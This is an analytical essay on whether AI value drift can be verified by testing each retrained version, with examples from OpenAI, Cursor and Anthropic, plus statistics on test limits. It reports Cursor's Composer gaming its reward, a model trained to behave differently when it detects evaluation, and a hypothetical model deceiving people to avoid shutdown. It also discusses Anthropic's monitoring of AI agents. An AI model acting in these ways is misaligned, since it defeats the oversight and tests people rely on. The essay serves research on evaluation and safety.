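# Does Confining AI Value Drift to Retraining Make It Checkable?

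## Weights, updates and value drift

AI value drift is an unintended change in an AI model's values after its developer has released it. The concern arises mostly with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because developers replace them with new versions every few weeks or months, often under the same product name. A model that refused a harmful request in May may comply with it in August, or a model that used to correct users' mistakes may start to flatter them, although the developer intended neither change.

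A common reply to concerns about value drift is that a released model's values can change only when the developer retrains it, because the numbers that make up the model stay the same while it answers users. The developer can then test each new version as it tested the first. Critics answer that testing the first version was the hard part, and that every round of training brings the same difficulty back.

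### What answering leaves alone and training alters

A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of simple processing units arranged in connected layers. Each connection has a weight, a number that gives its strength. Training algorithms, rather than people, set the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, explains that these algorithms adjust the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, so that it does better on the next attempt.

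When a user sends a message, the software turns the text into numbers and passes them through the model's layers, which multiply them by the weights to produce a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The software picks a fragment, usually at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the conversation and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. This process uses the weights without changing them, so the millionth user's message is processed with the same weights as the first user's. Because fragments are usually picked at random, an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question.

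Training adds a step after the model produces an output. An algorithm computes how far the output fell short of a target, works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the shortfall, and adjusts each weight in that direction. Developers mostly use two kinds of training to shape a chatbot's behavior.

One method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects example prompts with good replies and the algorithm makes those replies more probable. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formula for the shortfall on one example, −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model, with its present weights, assigns to the reply y after the prompt x. If that probability is close to 1, the shortfall is close to zero and the weights hardly change.

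The other is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and training favours those that score well. In a common version, people first compare pairs of replies, and the developer trains a second model on their choices to give any reply y to a prompt x a score, r(x, y). The algorithm then changes the weights of the chatbot to raise the average of

r(x, y) − β · D,

where D measures how far the chatbot's replies have moved from those of a reference copy, and β sets how heavily that movement counts against it. The penalty is there to stop training from pulling the model too far from where it began. It applies to the prompts that the developer trains on, though, and what happens on other prompts is left to the way the network generalises.

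In both methods the developer chooses the examples or the scores but not how each weight changes to satisfy them, so training can have side effects. Bhatia and colleagues found one when they trained the same small open model, Llama-3-3B, on two public datasets and asked it questions about immigration as training went on. Training on WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic tasks that teach a model to follow instructions in general, left neutrality unchanged and raised support for immigration by 0.15. A developer who chose Alpaca to get a model that follows instructions would also have made the model somewhat more pro-immigration.

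Reinforcement learning on a standard preference dataset changed values less, and Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it rarely realigns the values set by fine-tuning (the preferred and rejected replies in such datasets tend to express similar values). "Rarely" may be a little strong, since support on climate change rose by 0.20 in the same table. The fine-tuning started from models with no earlier chatbot training, and the reinforcement learning came after it, so none of these models was a finished product, whose values would probably be harder to shift. The sizes of the shifts may therefore not carry over to later updates, though the mechanism does.

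### Checkpoints, updates and lineages

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one moment of training. Developers save many checkpoints and release one. An update is a new version that the developer makes by training a released model further, so it is always a different checkpoint from the one before.

A test result applies only to the exact set of weights tested. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, point out that a released model gathers benchmark reports, an outside sign-off and a red-team review (a test by people who try to make the model misbehave), and that all of this must be redone after any usual method of writing something new into the weights, because the result is a different checkpoint. To get around part of this problem, they worked with the compressed form in which some developers ship their models, where each weight is rounded to one of sixteen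 levels. They trained new facts into such models while moving each weight so slightly that rounding it again gave back the shipped file. On published models, the method stored between 83% and 99% of a collection of facts. Because the model itself had changed, Liu and colleagues don't claim that the old test results hold for the updated version. Checking that the file on a server is unchanged is therefore not enough to show that earlier test results still apply, since the weights that actually produce the answers must also be unchanged.

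A lineage is a series of versions in which each replaces the last. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) announced the start of a short lineage on 5 May 2026, when GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant as the default model in ChatGPT. An update to its style followed on 28 May, the date given in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes the company as promising text that was easier to read, with "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses". The next update, on 24 June, made the model better at identifying the goal behind a question and keeping track of context over several exchanges, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's free GPT-5.5 model makes ChatGPT better at understanding context*. On 6 August OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro subscribers and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna for Free and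 Go users.

That makes four changes of default in about three months, and the last is a different kind of change from the two before it. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the August Sol as an updated version of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier release of which is still used in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Neither it nor the accompanying safety document describes GPT-5.6 as a further-trained GPT-5.5 Instant. So the August Sol seems to be an update of the earlier Sol but a replacement for GPT-5.5 Instant. Users can't tell an update from a replacement, because in both cases the same chat window starts to answer differently. The difference matters a lot to anyone who wants to check values, because an update starts from weights the developer has already tested, whereas a replacement may share little with its predecessor except the company's methods.

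### Values and the behaviour that is evidence for them

A model's values are the stable dispositions that determine what it pursues, favours or refuses across situations. A disposition concerns what would happen as well as what has happened. A glass on a shelf is fragile even if it never breaks. Using "values" in this sense does not imply that the model has feelings or beliefs.

Researchers disagree about how to define AI values. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) defines them as behavioural traits that a model can express in its output, partly on the grounds that AI systems lack human-like agency and beliefs. Bhatia and colleagues instead define values as hidden positions that underlie a model's replies, and treat the stance of a reply as evidence of them. They still measured behaviour. They asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, took five replies to each question,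 had GPT-4o classify the replies as supporting, neutral or opposed, and averaged the results. They had few alternatives, since researchers typically infer a model's values from what it does and have no direct access to them, as *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) observes.

A test of 550 questions can miss a change in values under either definition. If values are simply behaviour, they cover everything the model would write in reply to any prompt, and 550 questions are a small sample of that. The dispositional definition adds a reason to expect that the test will miss some changes. Standard training methods work on outputs, and *BACH-V* (2026) points out that this does not guarantee that a model learns the principle behind them. For example, two models might both refuse to help forge a prescription, one because training has given it a general tendency to avoid harm to patients, the other because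 the word "prescription" appeared in many of the requests that its training examples refused. They would give the same answer on the test but different answers to a request that didn't use the word.

### Evaluations and system cards

A behavioural evaluation judges a model by its outputs on chosen inputs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a typical one. OpenAI assembled difficult conversations modelled on real use, in categories such as self-harm and extremism, and ran the model on them without the finished product's outer safety filters. The score is the share of replies that do not break the company's policy. For mental health and related subjects, OpenAI also has a simulated user press the model over a long conversation and scores every reply, since some failures appear only after many exchanges.

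OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates are not representative of ordinary traffic. This is a sensible way to look for known weaknesses, but it concentrates the tests where someone has already found problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a more general "evaluation gap", in which performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

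A system card is a developer's report on the safety tests of a release. OpenAI's cards cover disallowed content, attempts to trick the model into misbehaving, factual errors, and abilities that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They usually also show the scores of earlier versions. The developer writes the card and selects most of the tests, so a card is best read as a careful report by someone with a stake in the results.

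### Drift, faults at release and changes of policy

Not every bad or surprising trait in a new version is drift. Some faults are there from the start. At its launch in May, GPT-5.5 Instant did significantly worse than GPT-5.3 Instant at avoiding gore and disallowed sexual content, and OpenAI added a separate filter to keep graphic sexual material from users. If the result reflects a disposition in the model, it is a case of misalignment at first release, and no later retraining is to blame. (Someone who starts the count at GPT-5.3 Instant could call the same result drift. A claim of drift needs a baseline, the earlier version against which one compares the new one.)

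Other changes are deliberate. OpenAI trained its August models to avoid romantic roleplay with users it believes are under 18, and announced this at the launch. A model that used to play along and now declines has changed, perhaps in its values as well as its behavior, but the developer intended the change. Whether the policy is right is a matter for argument, and testing can show only whether the training worked.

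Value drift is an unintended change in values after a model's first release. A possible example appears in the system card for the August models, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). In simulated conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol broke policy more often than the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, by a statistically significant margin. OpenAI is unlikely to have intended this. However, it saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users, and it promised to look into the disparity. The lower score might reflect a shift in the model's dispositions, a poorer ability to recognise a person in danger, or some quirk of the simulated users. And if GPT-5.6 was not developed from GPT-5.5 Instant, the episode is more a change in the product than a change in one model. Clear public examples of drift are hard to find, partly because a drop in a score is easier to establish than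 a change in values.

A chatbot's conduct can also change without any training. ChatGPT can draw on a user's past conversations, files and email, as OpenAI explained when it launched GPT-5.5 Instant. A model with the same weights can therefore give the same person different advice a month later. *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder--Decoder LLMs* (2026) describes a memory that a system revises at every turn of a conversation while the underlying model's weights stay frozen. The argument about retraining depends on the assumption that only the developer trains the model, and it doesn't cover changes that come through memory, prompts or the surrounding software.

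If a released model's values can change only when its developer retrains it, can the developer verify those values by testing each new version? Or does every update bring back the original problem of inferring a model's values from a limited sample of its behaviour?

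## The argument that retraining makes drift checkable

The case for relying on tests starts from the way developers release models. It has four premises:

1. A deployed model's weights determine its values.
2. The weights change only in training that the developer runs.
3. Each round of training yields a finished candidate, which the developer can hold back and test.
4. Tests good enough for the original model are good enough for the candidate.

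The conclusion is that drift adds no risk that testing cannot meet.

A careful defender of this argument needs to claim only that retraining leaves no more risk after testing than a first release does, which can be true even if the tests are unreliable. Suppose the tests before a first release would miss one in twenty models with bad values, and the developer accepted that risk when it released the model. If the same tests would also miss one in twenty bad updates, and bad updates are no more common than bad first versions, then anyone who accepted the first release has no special reason to object to the update. One in twenty may well be far too high, but that is an objection to releasing language models on the present evidence, and it would apply just as much if no model ever drifted.

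Hardly anyone seems to defend all four premises in print. The closest statement is probably the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), which describes the current practice of training a model, freezing its weights, evaluating it and deploying it. An evaluation of the frozen model "remains valid until the next discrete update", after which evaluators test again. But the paper does not champion the tests themselves, which it compares to a driving test in which the examiner watches the car for an hour. It describes current practice mainly to warn about what would happen if models began to learn while in use.

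Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has taken a position that is bolder in one respect. Premise 4 lets a developer reuse its old tests on a new model, whereas Anthropic proposed to reuse the old conclusion. According to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. It also argued that this assessment applied to future models within a specified scope. That limit makes the proposal more reasonable than it sounds, but someone still has to establish that a new model falls within the scope.

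### What separate versions make possible

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition. Values are dispositions, and a model's weights determine the probability of every reply to every prompt, so two models with identical weights have identical values, even if their memory or instructions differ.

Premise 2 holds for models that developers keep on their own servers but fails for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. A company that publishes its weights can test its own updates but not the versions other people make, so the argument doesn't cover those versions.

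Where premises 1 to 3 hold, they make it much easier to trace a change in a model's behavior to its source. Suppose a hospital uses a chatbot to answer staff questions, and in August a nurse notices it recommending doses for a drug when it used to refer such questions to a pharmacist. The hospital can look up which version it had in July and which it has now. The developer can then put the nurse's question to each version a hundred times, because replies vary at random. If the July version refers the question to a pharmacist 97 times and the August version only 60 times, the change almost certainly came with the update, and the developer knows which round of training to examine. Meanwhile, the hospital can return to the July version. The developer is responsible for the change, because nothing the nurses typed could have altered the weights.

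The developer could also have caught the problem before the nurse did. A frozen candidate model doesn't change during testing, so a team can spend three weeks trying to make it misbehave. Several teams can test the same model and compare results. An outside institute can be confident that its findings apply to the model users will get, provided the developer releases the same weights it handed over. If the results are bad, the developer can decide not to release the model.

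Some of these benefits help the developer more than anyone else. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative concedes that outsiders get little information about how often companies update their models. A company may have the exact date of a change in its records, while a hospital using the model knows only that the answers seem different.

### A model that learns while in use

A system without separate versions shows why they are useful. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant called CodeBot, whose weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects one of its suggestions. Before launch, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware. After launch, some users object to its refusals, saying for instance that they are security professionals and need the code for an authorised test. Many of them are telling the truth. Because CodeBot learns from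 user satisfaction, it will learn that people who object usually have a legitimate need, and it will start to give way more often, even though no one has attacked it. Six months later, the evaluators' report no longer describes the model in use.

The Initiative makes the same point using a model M. An institute tests M, and its report is useful because the developer then deploys M. If the model keeps learning after deployment, users soon encounter M′, M″ and so on, rather than the model the institute tested. New skills may also displace old restraints, because the same weights store both and nothing protects the part that safety training shaped. Constant testing may not solve this, because the model would also learn from the tests and might learn to pass them without becoming safer.

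CodeBot is a thought experiment, and the Initiative says that continual learning at scale has not arrived for the most advanced models. The contrast is also less sharp than it seems, because CodeBot's operator could save a copy of its weights every night and test the copy, which would restore a fixed object and a baseline. The operator would still lack a gate, because users would be on newer, untested weights by the time the results came in. Some of the Initiative's suggested remedies would in effect bring versions back, such as requiring a new evaluation whenever the model has moved a set distance from its tested state, or keeping detailed logs of what it has learned.

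The erosion of CodeBot's refusals doesn't depend on continuous learning either. A developer who collected six months of satisfaction ratings and trained on them all at once would reward the same habit of giving way. But that developer would have a chance to find the habit in the candidate model before releasing it. Premise 3 therefore deserves the most scrutiny, and a few companies already retrain quickly enough to cast some doubt on it.

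### Retraining every few hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains models on its users' reactions several times a day. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests daily. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward: 0.75 when a user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when the model suggests nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

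0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 0.25. Training on this reward pushes the model to speak up when it has better than a one-in-four chance of being useful and otherwise to stay silent. Cursor chose the rule, but its users supply the verdicts.

Cursor can validly calculate how to adjust the model's weights only from suggestions made by the current version, so after each adjustment it has to give users the new version to collect more data. In September 2025, it took Cursor 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a checkpoint and gather the data for the next step, or roughly 25 to 33 million requests at 400 million a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain call the approach unusual and note that most other providers release a new model only every few months.

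By March 2026 Cursor was doing something similar with Composer, a more capable model that reads files, runs commands and edits code for the user. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from people's interactions with the current checkpoint, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then runs test suites on the new checkpoint to check for significant regressions, and deploys it if the results are good.

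Taken literally, premises 2 and 3 hold for Composer. Cursor runs the training, each cycle ends in a finished checkpoint, and the tests come before the release. Composer differs from CodeBot in these respects. However, five hours have to cover data collection and training as well as the tests, which leaves little time for slow tests. Jackson and colleagues name only one of the test suites, Cursor's own CursorBench, and don't say whether any of them covers traits such as honesty.

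Cursor reports two cases in which training taught Composer something nobody wanted. In the first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail and so avoid the penalty for failing. In the second, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't changed the reward.

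The habit of asking questions to avoid blame is a fair small-scale example of drift, because it was unintended and concerned what the model avoided across many tasks rather than a gap in its knowledge. Jackson and colleagues credit "monitoring" with the discovery and don't mention the tests before each release, or say how many checkpoints had been released by then. This is modest evidence from a company describing its own successes, but it suggests that release tests every five hours can let an unwanted change through.

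Cursor replies that a model that cheats in an artificial training environment gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and soon show their displeasure. Each attempt to cheat therefore becomes, on Cursor's account, a kind of bug report. That seems right for faults that annoy users, but it is much less convincing for changes they like. A programmer whose assistant has stopped refusing dubious requests may be delighted and never complain.

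Checking is harder when a proper test takes longer than the gap between updates. Cursor reports no such conflict, but suppose a thorough examination, with people trying to provoke the model over long conversations, takes a week. With a new checkpoint every five hours, 33 more would appear before the first had been fully examined. The developer could hold everything back for the week, but then training would stop, because it needs fresh data from each new version. The developer could instead examine one checkpoint in 34 and give the others a quick test. Or it could release first and examine afterwards, but if the model failed, the developer would have to throw away a week's training, and users would already have had the bad model for a week.

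Testing every checkpoint quickly and a few thoroughly is probably a sensible compromise. How sensible it is depends on whether a serious change could appear and do damage between two thorough tests, which is hard to determine with a quick test. Cursor plans to explore versions of Composer for particular organisations, and these would multiply the work because each would have its own series of checkpoints.

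None of this makes premise 3 false, because the developer can still hold a candidate back, but doing so is more disruptive when training is frequent. A company that releases a model every three months can spend two weeks on tests and lose little. If a company trains on each day's reactions, every delay degrades the data the next step depends on, so people who want more testing have to argue against the training method itself. For now this is mostly a problem for specialised tools, because general chatbots still seem to change over weeks rather than hours, as the GPT-5.5 Instant lineage did.

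### Training led by AI systems

Premise 2 also assumes that the developer is a group of people who know what they are doing to the model. That is becoming less true. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, though its systems could not yet design and build their own successors unaided.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of AI's involvement in its own AI research and development in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less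 than 1% in February, and either led or closely collaborated on more than 90%. None of the measured work had reached AL5.

These figures don't refute premise 2, because the company still runs the training and can refuse to release the result. They also cover research and development as a whole, so they don't show what share of the work on any particular update Claude led. Anthropic compiled them from its own internal records, such as Slack messages. Still, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is fast, and it weakens some of the benefits that separate versions are supposed to bring.

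If drift is confined to retraining, the developer knows when a change happened. In the hospital example, the developer traced the fault to a round of training and could then examine what went into it. This works well if someone understood and approved the contents of that round. If an AI system assembled the data and wrote most of the code, the developer still has the date and the files, but there may be nobody who can explain why the data look as they do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

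Anthropic relies heavily on automated monitoring to fill the gap. In August, about 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were running at once on its main internal platform, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A monitor screens each action before it happens, and of more than a billion decisions that month it blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000. A separate system reviews finished work. Mint reports that it flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a human. Such monitoring may be good at catching an agent that deletes files or steals a password, but it is less likely to reveal that an innocent-looking choice of training examples will make the next model slightly more deferential.

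The tests may also not be independent of the model that helps to run them. Suppose the current model has a tendency to flatter that is too slight to notice. If it helps to select training examples for its successor, it may favour flattering replies. If it also grades the successor's test answers, it may mistake flattery for politeness. The fault then affects both the successor and the test, and comparing the successor with the current model won't expose it, because the current model has it too. Human examiners also have blind spots, but theirs are less likely to match the model's. Nothing in Anthropic's figures shows that this has happened. But the possibility gives a reason to doubt premise 4, because a test that was good enough when people wrote and graded it may not be good enough when a model from the same lineage takes over.

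Faster development could also bring Cursor's dilemma to the largest models. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an assessment that METR published in November 2026 (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. Staff told METR that most of the speed-up due to AI came from AI assisting people rather than working alone, and METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. If capabilities improve twice as fast and careful testing does not, a developer must either test less per unit of progress or hold back finished models. AI systems might speed up the testing too, but that again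 raises the question of independence.

Outsiders can confirm only part of this. METR had unusually deep access, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that evidence had been redacted. Readers therefore have to take a good deal on trust from both METR and Anthropic.

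### Can check, does check, has settled

The conclusion that testing can handle any risk drift adds conflates three claims. The first is that a developer *can* check each change before release, the second is that the developer *does* check it, and the third and strongest is that a passed check settles whether the model's values are what the developer intended.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough to show that a developer can check for drift. The case is strong for a large chatbot on its developer's own servers. It is weaker, though not hopeless, for a model like Composer, and it fails for a system like CodeBot because there is no candidate model to hold back.

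None of the four premises shows that developers do check for drift. Premise 3 is only that a developer can hold a candidate back and test it. The argument offers reassurance only if we add the premise that the developer tests every candidate, allows enough time for it, and withholds the ones that fail. Developers have sometimes withdrawn updates or cancelled releases, but only their record, not the fact that weights are frozen, can show whether they review updates as thoroughly as first versions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is sceptical even about government testing, and remarks in passing that an institute will avoid saying anything to upset the developer. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, embed them in the company, and have them verify its safety practices, which would provide evidence of how at least one company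 behaves.

The claim that a check settles the matter depends on premise 4, where "good enough" is ambiguous. It can mean good enough to justify a release, given the product's benefits and the risks the developer is willing to take, or good enough to establish what the model's values are. The parity argument requires only the first, weaker meaning, which is why it is so hard to refute. If the old tests were acceptable despite their gaps, the same tests should be acceptable again. But a defender who relies on this meaning can no longer claim that passing the tests settles anything about the model's values. To support that claim, they would have to show that the original tests established the first model's values. Critics deny this because the tests sample only some of a model's behaviour, and training can change the rest.

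## What the verification problem is and how an update inherits it

The verification problem is the difficulty of showing, from the evidence a developer can collect, that a model has the values the developer intended. Tests sample only a few of the situations a model will meet, models with different values can behave identically in those tests, and nobody has a complete standard of right behaviour to test against. A developer faces all three difficulties before the first release, when no drift has occurred.

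More testing helps with sampling, but it may not help distinguish models that behave alike, and it can't supply a missing standard.

### What 10,000 clean trials show

A model that passes 10,000 trials without a failure may still fail occasionally, because the trials could easily have missed a rare failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that all n trials pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, or 3 in 10,000 here, which is the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials of more than 30 people in which nobody had a suspected side effect, and warns against concluding from zero events that the drug does not cause that side effect.

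Even a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 can allow many failures when traffic is high. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the number of queries times the failure rate. ChatGPT received about a billion queries a day in December 2024, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count*. At that volume, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would allow 300,000 failures a day. By mid-2025, traffic had reached 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, and the same rate would allow 750,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day at a billion queries, the developer would need three billion trials without a failure.

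The limit is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far below it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that in drug safety, the rule can suggest that an unobserved side effect is more common than it really is. A developer can fairly say that the test didn't rule out 300,000 failures a day but gave no reason to expect them. But anyone who believes that the rate is much lower needs other evidence. How worrying the number is also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* uses three definitions, the narrowest counting only harmful replies and the broadest including gibberish, and 300,000 pieces of gibberish are much less worrying than 300,000 harmful replies.

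The calculation also assumes that the developer draws the trials at random from the same mix of queries that users will send, that the model behaves in the tests as it does in use, and that the grader recognises every failure. OpenAI deliberately concentrates its tests on hard cases, which breaks the first assumption, so the rule of three doesn't apply to them, though a clean pass on hard cases may well be better evidence than the rule would suggest. Even a representative sample of last month's queries can go out of date, since people who want forbidden help keep trying new wordings and sharing the ones that work.

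The trials must also be independent. Because replies vary at random, each trial combines a prompt with a random draw. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that every model tested sometimes failed when researchers repeated the same prompts under fixed settings, and that three or fewer attempts at a prompt can't establish how reliable the model is. A developer might therefore put each of 100 prompts to the model 100 times, which gives 10,000 trials but covers only 100 situations. If the model passes them all, the rule of three implies that it could still fail in up to 3 in 100 situations, a limit a hundred times weaker than the original.

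A small test can be used to forecast failures across a larger number of queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each query was to produce a bad reply, even when the probability was tiny, and found that the largest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries. This let them forecast failures for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. At that ratio, a test of 10,000 queries covers 10 million, or 1% of a billion. A larger test would cover more, but the method still forecasts only the kinds of behaviour that someone has thought to look for.

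A failure rate is also an awkward measure of values, because scattered mistakes may not reflect any disposition, while an important value may affect behavior only in unusual circumstances. For example, a model might be honest in every ordinary conversation and deceive people only when it expects them to shut it down, and 10,000 ordinary queries might not include that situation once. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly contrasts most AI research, which tries to improve average performance, with safety research, which has to put a limit on the worst case. On this view, the 0.1% of cases that a model failed are more informative than its score of 99.9%.

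### Different values, same answers

More trials would not help if models with different values gave the same answers throughout the test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) illustrates this with a simple simulated grid of 100 squares, in which an agent must cross a bridge over lava to reach a goal. Visible guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in the layouts the agent meets afterwards, where the lava is just as deadly.

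Santos-Grueiro considers three agents. One avoids lava whether or not there are guardrails. Another steers by the guardrails and fails when they are missing. The third aims to take as few steps as possible, so it follows the safe path where guardrails are dense but takes a risky shortcut where they are not. All three can get through the test layouts safely because those layouts have guardrails, and testing a million more like them would not distinguish the agents. Testing layouts without guardrails would, but the tester would first have to suspect that guardrails mattered.

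No analysis of test results can distinguish two models that behave alike in every tested situation but differently elsewhere. The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional rather than universal, and its practical importance depends on whether ordinary training produces such models. To show that they can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to comply when its prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation and to behave differently when it did not.

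This is a case of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro uses the term broadly enough to include an agent that merely reacts to guardrails. A model can behave differently in tests only if something it receives hints at whether it is in one, so developers have good reason to make tests resemble real use as closely as they can.

How much a pass should reassure a developer follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose that 10% of updates carry a harmful shift in values and that sound models pass the tests 95% of the time. (These figures are only illustrations.) The probability that an update which passes is nevertheless shifted is

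P(shift | pass) = P(pass | shift) × 0.10 / [P(pass | shift) × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90].

If shifted models pass 20% of the time, the probability that an update that passes is shifted is 0.02/0.875, or about 2.3%, down from 10% before the test. Out of 1,000 updates, 855 of the 900 sound ones pass and 20 of the 100 shifted ones pass, so the developer releases 875 updates, 20 of them shifted. If shifted models pass 95% of the time, 95 of them are released alongside the 855 sound ones, and the probability stays at 10%. The test still rejects some updates, but the developer learns nothing about the values of those that pass.

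More tests can reduce the sampling difficulty but not this one. Suppose the model passes a second, independent test, which shifted models again pass 20% of the time and sound models 95%. The probability of a shift would fall from 2.3% to about 0.5%. But if shifted models pass as often as sound ones, the probability stays at the original 10% even after the model passes a hundred tests.

Nobody knows how often models with shifted values pass the tests. To measure this, a developer would need models whose values are known to have shifted. Researchers can build some by planting faults, but the resulting estimate applies to planted faults, and accidental ones may be easier or harder to find. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* follows the philosopher Karl Popper in arguing that safety claims should survive severe tests. In Bayesian terms, a severe test is one that a model with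 bad values would probably fail. A long list of passes is little evidence that a test is severe, since a very easy test would produce the same list.

### The missing standard

Even if a test exposed every disposition a model has, someone would still have to decide which ones are right. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gives several reasons why this is hard. People's values conflict, so someone has to choose whose values, and which ones, the model should follow. People's behavior is incomplete evidence of what they want, and the consequences of helping them may depend on facts that nobody knows yet. For example, helping a drug company improve how a protein binds may be harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on similar binding. Values also change over time, and using AI may itself change them.

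Großmann's example of bias shows that even a modest target requires judgement. Researchers who removed stereotypes from a system's word associations took out the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". That seems reasonable, but they could not have determined by measurement which link was the stereotype.

Verification as defined here is a narrower task, because it requires checking a model only against the developer's intentions, not against ethics as a whole. The developer still has to know what those intentions are. A policy on medical advice might settle thousands of cases and still leave it unclear whether a hospital's chatbot should tell a nurse the maximum dose of a drug when no pharmacist is on duty. If the original model refused to answer and the updated model answers, whether the change is drift or an improvement depends on an intention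 the developer may never have formed.

Großmann argues for fixing the target before looking at the results, because afterwards almost any bad outcome can be described as unintended. This matters especially for value drift, because a developer that hasn't stated its intentions in advance can call the changes users like "intended" and the rest "drift", or deny that any drift has occurred. Writing down more in advance would help a lot, though no document will cover everything.

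Großmann discusses a proposal to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process, so that nobody has to find the one correct set of values. Großmann replies that this moves the problem to defining a fair process. That reply seems a little hasty, because people who disagree about nearly everything else often agree on how to hold a vote. But the resulting principles would still be general, and someone would have to apply them to the nurse's case.

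### What impossibility proofs add

Some writers argue that verification is mathematically impossible, usually citing Rice's theorem. The theorem, proved in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. "Never produces a harmful output" is one such property. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with a program that runs a supposed verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict, misbehaving if the verifier has approved it. Any verifier meant to handle all programs must therefore get this one wrong.

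A developer needs to check only one network, not all programs. Melo and colleagues point out that an ordinary network performs a fixed amount of computation on an input of fixed size. If the input has L bits, one could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs and judge every output, so the question is decidable. This is infeasible in practice, because a prompt of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, has 8,000 bits, and the number of possible prompts of that length has more than 2,400 digits. The checker would also need the missing standard for judging outputs.

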